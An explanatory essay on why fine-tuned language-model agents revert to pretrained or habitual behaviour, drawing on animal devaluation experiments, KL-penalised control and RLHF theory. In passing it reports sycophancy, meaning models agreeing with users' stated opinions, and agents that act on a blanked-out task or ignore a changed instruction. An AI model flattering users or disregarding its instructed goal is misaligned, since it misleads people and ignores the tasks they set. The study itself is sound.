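# Habits, default policies and goals: when fine-tuned AI agents fall back on pretrained behaviour

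## Policies, habits and what it means for an agent to fall back

Developers train a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it for more specific tasks, such as answering questions helpfully, fixing bugs or running a web browser for a user. The second stage changes much of the model's behaviour, but it starts from whatever the first stage produced, and sometimes the earlier behaviour comes back.

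*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simple case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks text as a user's message. It closed a quotation mark and continued with the settings block of a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code and text, down to the Python version number. This is quite a reasonable guess at what might follow that sentence in a huge collection of documents, but it is useless to someone who wants a poem. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, fully trained models usually continue text outside the chat format much as models that have only been pretrained do.

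When does a model trained to pursue a goal go back to the behaviour it had before that training? Psychologists have spent more than forty years studying when rats and people act to achieve an outcome and when they act from habit, which sounds like a similar question. It is unsettled whether their theories predict anything about language models, partly because "habit", "default" and "fallback" each have several meanings.

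### Policies, base models and post-training

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy gives a probability for every possible next token. When the model works as an agent, some of those tokens form commands, such as a click or a file edit, and the results come back as more text. A system can have a policy without wanting anything, as a thermostat does.

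Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict how documents continue. The resulting model, before any further training, is called the base model. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, as Marks and colleagues point out, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story about two coworkers after the same promotion, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. A base model therefore already has many tendencies, which are called its pretrained dispositions.

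Post-training, also called fine-tuning, is everything after pretraining. Developers show the model examples to imitate, or they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A base model can act as a rudimentary assistant even without post-training. Researchers got one to do so by showing it fourteen sample conversations and letting it continue the next one. A base model's behaviour depends heavily on the text it is given, so it can only be meaningfully described for a specific situation.

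### The devaluation test

A rat presses a lever and gets food. It might press because it expects food and wants it, or the cage might have come to trigger pressing regardless of what the rat expects or wants. The rat would press in either case, so watching it press can't show which explanation is right.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated them by changing what the food was worth to the rats. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and put the rats off one of the two foods by making them ill after they ate it, using a drug (lithium chloride, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).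 For the experimental group, this was the food they had pressed the lever for. For the control group, it was the other food. Both groups had therefore been made ill and put off a food, and they differed only in whether pressing had produced that food. The experimenters then returned the lever and counted presses without delivering any pellets.

The test only works if the rats get no pellets. Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that a rat given pellets during the test could learn then that pressing now brings something nasty. Without pellets, any difference between the groups has to come from what the rats already knew, which is that the lever gives this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. The rats with an aversion to their earned food pressed less than the controls. When Adams and Dickinson later let both groups work for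 the foods again, the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing didn't come from one group having had the worse illness.

Behaviour that passes this test is goal-directed, meaning that it changes when the value of its outcome changes or when its link to that outcome changes. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers and that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. So the 1981 rats were mostly not showing habits. Clear cases of habit came from a different training schedule. Rats stay sensitive to devaluation if each press has a fixed chance of producing food, but they often don't if food only becomes available after some time has passed, so that pressing faster brings little extra. Perez and Dickinson recount a 1983 experiment that matched the chance of reward per press across the two schedules. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats trained on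 the fixed-chance schedule but not in those trained on the time-based one.

Sensitivity to devaluation is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but insensitivity is weaker evidence of habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, list other reasons why a subject might carry on: it is confused, it never learned which action produces which outcome, or it has noticed that rewards have stopped and is trying things out. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sugar water. After a single bout of illness, they cut back on the second action but not the first, which would have looked like a habit. But the first action also fell among rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test, because they had needed to find out that they now disliked it.

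Habits are even harder to demonstrate in people. Several laboratory experiments have failed to produce them through long practice, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation procedures lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

Writers on AI often use "habit" more loosely than psychologists do. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiles 18 models on 23 aspects of how they carry out everyday tasks, such as how they seek information and present results, and finds the profiles stable enough to tell models apart. Fine-tuning a model on another model's work left much of its original profile intact. This shows that the tendencies persist, but not yet that they are habits in the psychologists' sense, since a tendency can also persist because it keeps serving the goal. Distinguishing the two would require changing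 the goal and checking whether the tendency remains.

### Measuring the distance from a default

Claims about moving away from a default, or back to it, need a measure of distance. The usual one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Write π for the agent's policy and π0 for the default policy, the baseline from which one measures; for a fine-tuned model the obvious baseline is the base model. In a given situation, with the sum running over all actions a,

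D(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π0(a)]

Take an invented coding agent with two options, to submit its work at once or to run the tests first. Suppose the default policy submits at once with probability 0.9 and runs the tests with probability 0.1, and that post-training makes the two equally likely. Then

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The divergence is 0.511 nats, or 0.74 bits with logarithms to base 2. One can read it as the average extra surprise per choice for someone who expected the default but watched the new policy, compared with someone who knew the new policy.

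A policy that always runs the tests has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the default, more than four times that of the even split. If the default gave testing no chance, the divergence would be infinite. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result (to 0.37 for the even split), so the divergence isn't a true distance. Over a whole reply, the expected divergences at each token add up, so small differences per token can become large ones over a thousand tokens. Some theories treat each nat as a penalty that the agent has to make up in reward, but the divergence itself only measures the size of a change in policy, not whether the change served any goal.

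### Three things people call fallback

Strictly, fallback is a return to the base model's behaviour in a situation where the trained goal requires something else. The cat poem is an imperfect example, because post-training arguably didn't cover bare text with no user. Marks and colleagues describe a better one, in which Claude Opus 4.5 received a proper user message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder that programmers use in templates. A helpful assistant would have asked what the user meant, but the model wrote a long stretch of Python, apparently the rest of a script for sending requests to Anthropic's own models. The model continued a document even though the conversation format was in place and the trained goal applied.

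Post-training also instils dispositions of its own, and these can appear where nobody intended them. An observer may well mistake this for a return to pretrained behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised one of two tasks on the toss of a coin: an easy dice problem or a script for poisoning a city's water. The model only had to continue the user's sentence, but it wrote "heads", the result that led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over fifty versions of the test, which swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin, the base model typically gave each result about even odds, which rules out the explanation that internet text simply tends to avoid the harmful outcome. The preference therefore came from post-training, even though it appeared outside the assistant's turn, where the cat poem would lead one to expect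 the base model's behaviour.

An agent can also copy from its context. Deep in a task, it has a long record of its own recent actions, which can suggest the next step regardless of any goal. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a set of science exercises and an online shop, and replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx". The agents were free to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the science exercises and 94.6% in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the recent history pointed to an obvious next move, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% of the time when a choice was still open.

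This behaviour might partly be fallback, since pretraining teaches models to continue patterns. But its content comes from the last few pages of text, not from a standing default, and base models don't necessarily respond to such text the way fine-tuned ones do. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, changes how models process repeated material. To call the behaviour a return to the base model, one would have to test the base model in the same situation.

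Comparison with the base model shows that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user states, is partly a relapse into pretrained behaviour and partly a product of post-training, although it looks like a typical result of training on human approval. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry a stated opinion into the answer, and found them at work in the base model too. Post-training had amplified them. The ten strongest of the early components had an average effect of 0.116 after instruction tuning, against 0.051 before. The study presented the wrong answer to both models in the same wording, as a bare assertion of fact, so that an effect of phrasing would not be mistaken for an effect of training.

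Matching behaviour doesn't establish matching policies. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models in one direction and then in the other until their scores on the behaviour returned to baseline. The models still gave the first round's training data a higher probability than the base model did, and the difference was generally larger when the first round had lasted longer. They had therefore fallen back completely as measured by score, but not as measured by KL divergence. An agent can also miss its goal because the task is too hard for it, without having fallen back on anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this confound for any attempt to infer goals from behaviour.

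### Whose goal?

A trained goal is one that post-training rewards or demonstrates, while an instructed goal exists only in the prompt. The two are connected because most post-training rewards following the prompt, but they can easily differ. When they do, it is unclear which goal "the agent abandoned its goal" refers to.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept an agent's situation fixed but replaced its task with one that made the originally recorded next action wrong. They then counted how often the model took that action anyway. This is about as close as anyone has come to a devaluation test for language agents, though it changes the desired outcome through an instruction rather than experience. In most settings, the model took the wrong action more often as fine-tuning went on. One model correctly restated its new task, to put two cellphones in the safe, and then put the phone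 it was holding in the drawer.

This looks a lot like a habit by the devaluation standard. But it isn't fallback, because more fine-tuning made it worse, and what persisted, despite the instructed goal, was the kind of action that fine-tuning had demonstrated. The starting point that Liu and colleagues label "Base" doesn't help here, since at least three of their seven models had already been instruction-tuned. An agent that ignores its instructions may be reverting to pretrained behaviour or following its post-training too closely, and the two problems would need quite different remedies.

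### Five views and four questions

Five views of fine-tuned agents give different accounts of when fallback should happen:

- Overriding a default policy has a price, and an agent departs from the default only as far as the reward pays for it.
- A fine-tuned model is its pretrained model reweighted, with some of the base model's outputs now more likely and others less.
- Habits and goals compete for control of each action, and a process of arbitration settles which of them gets it.
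- Post-training selects a persona, one of the many characters that the base model can simulate, and behaviour follows from that character's traits.
- Post-training builds new drives that belong to no character in the pretraining text.

They differ on four questions. Does post-training overwrite the pretrained default, or does the default survive inside the model? When an input is unlike anything in post-training, does the agent return to the default, stay in character or follow some new drive? Does giving the agent less time to deliberate bring out the default, as one would expect if planning is slow and habit is quick? Over a long task, does the agent drift towards its base model or towards whatever has accumulated in its context?

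## The view that overriding a default policy has a price

The simplest of the five views is that an agent follows its default policy unless doing something else brings enough extra reward. Engineers developed the mathematics behind this view to control machines. Neuroscientists later used it to explain habits and mental effort, and developers of language models use a version of it when they penalise a model for departing from its initial policy during reinforcement learning. The view's main appeal is that it lets us calculate how much default behaviour to expect.

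### The trade-off

KL control means choosing the policy that maximises reward minus a cost proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the default. For a single choice, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(a) × r(a) − λ × D(π ‖ π0)

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, so the sum is the policy's average reward. The control weight, λ, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of departure from the default policy. Its usual symbol in language-model papers is β.

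One can find the best policy without trying out candidates. Multiply each action's default probability by exp(r(a)/λ), and call the total of these products Z. Dividing each product by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to one:

π*(a) = π0(a) × exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = λ × ln[π*(a)/π0(a)] + λ × ln Z. Put that in place of r(a) in the objective. The π0 terms cancel, leaving

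J(π) = λ × ln Z − λ × D(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same whatever the agent does. The second part is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

By default, the coding agent from before submits at once with probability 0.9 and runs the tests with probability 0.1. Suppose that submitting at once gives a reward of 0 and running the tests gives a reward of 2. At λ = 1, testing gets a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for submitting, so the agent should run the tests about 45% of the time. At λ = 0.5, the weight for testing rises to 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and the agent should run the tests about 86% of the time. If the two actions give the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the agent keeps its default probabilities.

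It may seem odd that the best policy at λ = 1 picks the worse action more than half the time. The reason is that reliability is expensive when it means always doing something that the default rarely does:

| Policy at λ = 1 | Average reward | Cost of departure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default (tests 10%) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best policy (tests 45%) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Always run the tests | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

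Always running the tests scores worse than not departing from the default at all.

With two actions, the formula is simpler in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. The agent's log odds equal the default's log odds plus the difference in reward divided by λ. For the coding agent to be equally likely to test or submit, the reward for testing must exceed the reward for submitting by λ × ln 9, or about 2.2 at λ = 1. An action that has zero probability under the default stays at zero however large its reward.

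On this view, fallback is a matter of degree. An agent returns to its default completely only where every action earns the same reward, and strictly that isn't fallback, because no other action would serve the trained goal better. Fallback happens where another action would serve the goal better, but by too little to outweigh the penalty for departing from the default. There should be more of it when the better action was very unlikely by default, and less when the difference in reward is larger.

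### Why a price makes planning easier

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, argued that a sensible agent could have a penalty for overriding its default policy because the penalty makes planning several steps ahead much easier. This reason doesn't depend on laziness or limited energy.

Planning is hard because decisions depend on each other. Whether to turn left at one junction depends on which way one would turn at the next, and so on, so the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Standard methods deal with this by working out how good each situation is under some policy, improving the policy, and repeating until nothing changes.

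In Todorov's version of the problem, each system has "passive dynamics", the probabilities with which it moves from one state to the next if nobody intervenes. The agent can change those probabilities freely, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new ones and the passive ones. In his simplest example, the agent can bias a fair coin, and it loses 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. Making the coin always land tails would incur a penalty of 0.69 nats, which is more than the 0.5 that the agent expects to lose by leaving the coin alone.

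In problems with many steps, the best choice at each step has the same closed form as π*, so the search over actions drops out. Let q(x) be the immediate cost of being in state x, and let v(x) be the total cost still to come from there if the agent acts as well as possible. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), and shows that

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′|x) × z(x′)

where p(x′|x) is the passive probability of moving from x to x′. A state's desirability is thus the average desirability of its possible successors under the default, scaled down by the state's own cost. The equation is linear, since it only multiplies the unknown values by known numbers and adds them, and a computer can solve it for all states at once. By Todorov's reckoning this takes as much work as half of one round of the standard method.

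He used it to find the shortest path from each router to a given destination on a map of 190,914 internet routers. His method ran about five times as fast as a conventional one. It only approximates the path lengths, because it still penalises departures from the default, but when he made the penalty for each step large enough, every error was smaller than one step and rounding down recovered the exact answer. So a planner biased towards its default can still find almost exactly the right plan if the rewards are large compared with the bias.

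### Habits as a learned default

Todorov's defaults were mostly random walks, which nobody would call habits. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, proposed that the brain plans in this way and that habits are a side effect. They call the theory linear reinforcement learning. Its central equation is

exp(v*/λ) = M × P × exp(r/λ)

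The vector v* holds the best achievable value of each ordinary state, after subtracting the penalties for departing from the default policy. The vector r holds the rewards at the possible goals, and P holds the probabilities of moving directly from each ordinary state to each goal under the default policy. M, the "default representation", is a table of how close each ordinary state is to every other under that policy.

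M doesn't depend on the rewards at the goals, so when a goal gains or loses value, the agent can get a new plan for every state by changing r and multiplying again, without searching. Piray and Daw illustrate this with an experiment that Tolman and Gleitman published in 1949, in which rats explored a maze with two rewarding boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On the next trial, the rats avoided the path to that box, although they hadn't walked it since the shocks. A simulated agent did the same when Piray and Daw lowered the reward at one box from 5 to −5.

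This is in effect a devaluation test, and the agent passes it. Having a default policy, and being penalised for departing from it, doesn't by itself make an agent insensitive to what its actions achieve. Psychologists who think of habit as a reflex that doesn't depend on the outcome at all are describing something more extreme.

Habits form when the agent learns its default policy from its own behaviour. In Piray and Daw's simulations, each move the agent makes slightly raises that move's default probability, whether or not it paid off, much as in theories that treat habit as repetition without value. After enough repetition, the default strongly favours the agent's usual moves. The result is what Piray and Daw call a soft habit, in which the agent still weighs rewards but is biased towards those moves, more strongly when λ is larger.

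Their four-room simulation shows when such a habit helps and when it hurts. An agent spent 1,000 episodes finding a goal at a fixed place in one of four connected rooms, and its default policy gradually came to favour the route there. When the goal then moved to another spot in the same room, this agent did better than one with a uniform default, because most of the old route was still right. When the goal moved to a different room, the practised agent did worse and tended to enter the old room first, even though its planning took account of the goal's new location.

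The default and the amount of practice were the same in both cases, but the overlap between the new task and the old one differed. If pretraining gives a language model a default in this sense, the same default should speed up learning on some tasks and cause errors on others, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is good or bad for the model in general.

The Stroop effect is the best-known evidence that people can override a bias, but with a penalty. People see the name of a colour printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink. They are slower at this than at reading the word, and make more mistakes, presumably because they have had far more practice at reading. In Piray and Daw's account, the default policy makes reading the word likely and naming the ink unlikely, so naming the ink reliably carries a larger penalty. The account also implies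 that people should make fewer mistakes when correct answers earn more. Piray and Daw cite an experiment by Krebs and colleagues, with 20 participants, in which the prospect of money reduced Stroop errors.

To simulate this, Piray and Daw assumed a default probability of 0.2 for naming the ink and a reward of 2 for getting it right. With these values and λ = 1, the formula for π* gives a probability of about 65% for the correct answer, and doubling the reward would raise it to 93%. Because they chose the numbers rather than estimating them, the simulation shows that the formula can produce an effect in the right direction but doesn't test whether the predicted size is right.

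A result from rats comes closer to the case where rewards are equal. The rats first learn that a signal predicts a particular food, and separately that pressing a lever produces that food. When the signal later appears, they press that lever more than one that produces another food, even though the signal doesn't affect what the levers do. Corbit and colleagues found that this persisted after the rats had eaten their fill of both foods. Piray and Daw's explanation is that the signal shifts the default policy towards the food that usually follows it. When the rats have nothing to gain from either lever, the best policy is the default, so their choices reflect the full shift.

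### Defaults that know less or have to stay simple

A default policy can be learned from the agent's own behaviour. But if it can learn everything the agent does, it becomes a copy of the agent's policy, and there is no difference between the two left to penalise. The default therefore needs some constraint that keeps it simpler than the agent's policy.

One solution is to hide information from the default policy. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, trained agents with simulated bodies to walk to targets, push boxes and collect apples in mazes. They trained a default policy alongside each agent, but often let it sense only the state of the body, such as the angles of the joints, and not where the target was. Such a default can at best learn the agent's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. For a four-legged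 walker heading for a series of targets, that average behaviour was walking. The KL divergence between agent and default stayed low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the walker had to stop and turn.

The default policy made learning considerably faster when rewards were rare and the body was complicated, because it kept the agent walking while it searched for rewards. It had little or no effect when the body was simple or rewards were frequent, and it didn't help when it received the same information as the agent. In a separate set of 3D environments with 648 possible actions, even a default that received no input was useful. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, which is a reasonable way to explore an unfamiliar maze.

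Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, let the default see everything but made complexity expensive. Their agent consists of two neural networks of the same size, which receive the same inputs. The control network chooses the actions. The default network learns to imitate the control network. Training maximises three terms together:

average reward − λ × D(π ‖ π0) − κ × complexity of the default network

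They call this minimum description length control, after the data compression principle that the best description of some data is the rule and list of exceptions with the shortest combined length. Here the default network is the rule and the control network's departures from it are the exceptions. To limit complexity, Moskovitz and colleagues add random noise to the default network's connections and reward it for tolerating more noise, because a noisy connection can carry less information. If κ is too small, the default becomes as complicated as the agent's whole behaviour, and if it is too large, the default becomes nearly random and the control network must constantly override it.

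In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, and a cue showed where the goal was. The goal was in the top left corner in 90% of episodes and in the bottom right corner in the rest. After 30,000 episodes, the agent went to the bottom right corner whenever the cue pointed there. When the researchers then switched off the control network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the top left corner every time.

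In a similar navigation task, Moskovitz and colleagues observed the default network learning to ignore the goal cue during training, even though the cue was not hidden from it. They compare the result to a study of people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who often ended up at familiar places when they were trying to find new ones. This is a very clear example of fallback, because the old behaviour was present all along but the intact agent showed no sign of it. However, it depends on having a separate network for the default, which an ordinary fine-tuned language model doesn't have.

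Changing the penalty for departing from the default policy had a less drastic effect. In another task, the agent used several features to judge which of two options was better. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, it relied mostly on the single most informative feature, as people often do. With a smaller penalty (λ = 0.01), it weighed the features more evenly, but the default network kept the one-feature rule.

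The same setup reproduces the Stroop effect after training in which word reading made up 80% of the trials. The two networks diverged most when the agent had to name the colour and the word said something else. The agent was also slowest on those trials, as measured by how many times Moskovitz and colleagues had to show it the stimulus before it settled on an answer. When they let an agent choose between versions of the task with many or few such conflicts, it tended to choose the one with few. People do this too, and it is one of the better reasons for thinking that departing from the default has a price, because a mere bias would explain the mistakes but not the avoidance.

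Longer training also made the agent slower to change. Moskovitz and colleagues gave it a choice between a lever that gave a reward of 1 half the time and "leisure" that always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards, and the agent got another 750 trials to adjust. The longer the first phase had been, the more the agent was still pressing at the end. Early in training, the control network had learned to press but the default network had not, so the agent could stop with little penalty. Later, the default network had learned to press too, and the agent incurred a penalty for departing from it when it stopped. When the researchers removed the default network, the effect shrank.

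Moskovitz and colleagues call this contingency degradation, a test in which experimenters break the link between an action and its reward. In the usual version, the food keeps coming whether or not the rat presses the lever, whereas here pressing the lever stopped producing a reward. The pattern matches findings in extensively trained animals, but it fits people less well, given the failed attempts to produce habits in them.

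Practice can also reverse a default. MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call coloured shapes by arbitrary colour names, so that a certain shape might be "blue" whatever its actual colour. At first, the actual colour interfered with naming the shape more than the shape's name interfered with naming the colour. After much practice at naming shapes, the reverse was true. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent showed the same reversal when they trained it on one task for 30,000 trials and then on the other for 45,000. On this account, a response is automatic only in the sense that it has been practised more than its rival.

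### Measuring departures in people

In all of these simulations, the researchers know what the default is because they built it. To apply the idea to people, researchers have to find out what people would do by default, and Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) found a good way to do this in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*. They reanalysed an experiment by Boone and colleagues in which participants walked through a virtual maze along a marked route five times, passing 12 landmarks. In each of 40 trials, participants then had to get from one landmark to another. One group could take any route, and the other was told to take a shortcut.

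Lancia and colleagues took the trained route as the default policy and used the KL divergence to measure how far each participant's path departed from it, a quantity they call the path's control information. They also computed the shortest path possible for each amount of control information, which gives a curve of the best possible trade-offs. A participant who follows the trained route all the way can lie on this curve, as can one who takes the shortest possible path. Someone who sets off in one direction and then doubles back lies well below it, because their path departs from the default but saves little distance.

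Participants told to take shortcuts found shorter routes on average and departed further from the trained route per step. But only around a quarter of them came very close to the curve, compared with about a third of those who could choose freely. The free group also departed more on trials where the shortest path saved more steps over the trained route, as expected if people depart only as far as the saving justifies. This relation was modest but statistically reliable (p = 0.01). The shortcut group showed no such relation (p = 0.49), so the layout of the maze alone is less likely to explain the free group's result.

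I would be cautious about reading this as a measurement of mental cost, though.

The calculation assigns a high information cost to walking the trained route backwards, which Lancia and colleagues themselves don't find very plausible. Time would be a more direct sign of effort, but participants set off after about two seconds on average, and how long they waited was unrelated to the information cost of the path. They stopped and looked around more at places where the right move depended heavily on the goal (a correlation of 0.61). But this dependence on the goal differs from distance from the trained route, and a simple count of how many shortest paths run through a place predicted the stops just as well (0.64). Participants who took the shortest path stopped to look around less than the others. Lancia and colleagues suggest that these participants had planned the route before moving, but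 then one would expect them to have waited longer before setting off.

### Is the price measured or fitted?

The formula for π* has three ingredients: the default, the rewards and the control weight. Anyone who can adjust them after seeing the behaviour can explain whatever happened. Suppose that the coding agent runs the tests 45% of the time, and that testing is worth 2 more than submitting. A default of 0.1 with λ = 1 accounts for this, but so does a default of 0.25 with λ = 2.2. In fact, one can take any policy that gives every action some chance, any set of rewards and any λ, and work backwards to a default that makes the policy optimal:

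π0(a) = π(a) × exp(−r(a)/λ), rescaled to add up to one

So saying that an agent fell back because its default was strong explains nothing unless someone has independently measured the default's strength.

Researchers have mostly chosen or fitted these quantities. Piray and Daw set λ to 1 in nearly all their simulations, and to 10 in one where large rewards would otherwise have produced numbers too big for the computer. Doubling λ has the same effect as halving every reward, so the value of λ means little without an agreed scale for rewards. Their default policy was uniform for most of the planning problems, learned for the four rooms and assumed for the Stroop task.

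Moskovitz and colleagues kept the same weights for most of their tasks, which counts in their favour. But for a task that psychologists use to distinguish planning from simpler learning, they searched 54 combinations of settings. They reported a clean division of labour between the two networks at one combination and a mixture at another. Experiments with people have found both patterns, so either result would have fit the theory. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* builds the KL penalty into its model of an animal's behaviour. This may well be a useful way to study animals' goals, but it can't provide evidence for the penalty because it assumes it.

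One can still test the view by observing the agent where its rewards are equal, which reveals the default, and then varying the reward in known steps. If the coding agent runs the tests 10% of the time when the rewards are equal and 45% of the time when testing is worth 2, then λ has to be 1 and there is nothing left to adjust. The agent should run the tests 23% of the time when they are worth 1, and 86% of the time when they are worth 4. A rigid habit wouldn't respond to the reward at all, and an agent with no penalty for departing from its default would switch completely as soon as testing earned any extra reward. The Stroop data that Piray and Daw use can't settle this, because they only cover trials with and without a reward, and a formula with two free parameters can fit any two points.

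Piray and Daw also make a riskier prediction. Their planner is built on the assumption that it can control what happens next, so it overrates situations where the outcome depends on luck, such as an even gamble between winning 10 and losing 10. People who plan this way should make the same mistake, or take noticeably longer because they have switched to a slower method. As of 2021, Piray and Daw knew of no experiment that had tested this.

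Even a good fit would not explain why departing from the default carries a penalty. The same penalty follows whether the agent needs to plan efficiently, treats the default as a prior belief about what usually works, or prefers behaviour with a short description. Piray and Daw acknowledge that the penalty alone produces the Stroop effect and similar biases, whether or not the agent plans ahead. These findings are therefore decent evidence that people incur a penalty for overriding a default, but much weaker evidence for any particular explanation of it.

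Language models are in one respect better subjects for such a test than rats or people, because researchers can read a base model's probabilities directly. This helps only if the base model is the default. In MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment, practice changed which response was automatic, and post-training might do the same to a model. An agent with little reward at stake would then return to a habit from post-training, and its pretrained behaviour might not come back at all. The control weight is also uncertain, because developers choose one for training but a finished model doesn't calculate a penalty each time it picks a token. Researchers would have to infer any effective penalty that remains from how far the model's probabilities differ from the base model's.

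## The view that a fine-tuned model is its pretrained model, reweighted

Developers of language models adopted the KL penalty to solve practical problems. Researchers later argued that it turns a fine-tuned model into a reweighted copy of the pretrained one, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If they are right, anyone who knows the rewards and the base model's probabilities can calculate where pretrained behaviour will persist.

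### How the penalty entered language-model training

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a small network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody, but its tunes wandered. They wanted to reward it for following rules of music theory, but such rules cover only part of what makes a tune good, and training on them alone could have overwritten what the network had learned from real music. So they kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalised the new one for departing from it. They used the same method to generate molecules, written as strings of characters, that might work as drugs.

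They also tried the simpler method of adding the log of each note's probability under the fixed copy to its reward. This favours likely notes, but the best policy is then to play the single highest-scoring note every time. The KL penalty includes the same term and another that rewards the policy for staying varied.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four responses to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to maximise

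R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. Averaged over the model's own responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence, so this is KL control with β as the control weight.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the responses varied and partly to keep them similar to the text that people had judged, because the reward model's scores might be unreliable on other text. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, deliberately using pretrained behaviour to cover what the reward left out.

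The default in this kind of training is often a model that has already been fine-tuned, rather than the base model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the default is often a model already trained to imitate example responses. In one phase of its experiments, *ARMOR* (2026) resets the default to the best policy found so far. If a model trained in these ways falls back, it should fall back on an earlier stage of its post-training.

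The control weight β wasn't always fixed either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the default policy, so in some experiments they chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% per update, to reach it. Because β in such a run takes whatever value holds the model at that distance, it is hard to interpret as the amount of reward that a nat of divergence is worth.

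### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the best policy under the penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule. It multiplies each response's default probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence and rescales. On this reading, the pretrained model is a prior over responses, the reward is evidence about which responses people want, and a smaller β gives that evidence more weight. The goal of training is then to bring the model as close as possible to the resulting posterior.

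This explains why the penalty is more than a precaution. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be a mistake even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should be able to produce a range of text. Their argument is less convincing for agents. Someone who wants a bug fixed usually wants the best fix every time, and a developer who values variety could reward it directly. The case for the prior is stronger when the reward is unreliable, because the prior contains information that the reward lacks.

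One can reach the same kind of posterior without any training. If the only requirement is that the model never swears, one can sample responses from the base model and discard any that contain a swear word. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, so one that was three times as likely as another still is. The outputs of a perfectly fine-tuned model would be indistinguishable from those of this filtered base model.

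The same holds for any reward: two responses that earn equally much keep the odds they had under the base model. Take an invented coding agent that earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 otherwise:

| Response | Base model | Reward | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug and explains the change | 5% | 1 | 16% | 25% |
| Fixes the bug without explaining | 15% | 1 | 49% | 75% |
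| Doesn't fix the bug | 80% | 0 | 35% | 0.02% |

A smaller penalty nearly eliminates the failures, but the agent still leaves out the explanation three times as often as it includes one. If the developers wanted explanations, they will see pretrained behaviour that no amount of training on this reward should remove. Strictly, this isn't fallback, because the trained goal never included explaining. It would be fallback if people had consistently preferred explanations in their comparisons and the reward model had failed to learn that preference on some kinds of prompt.

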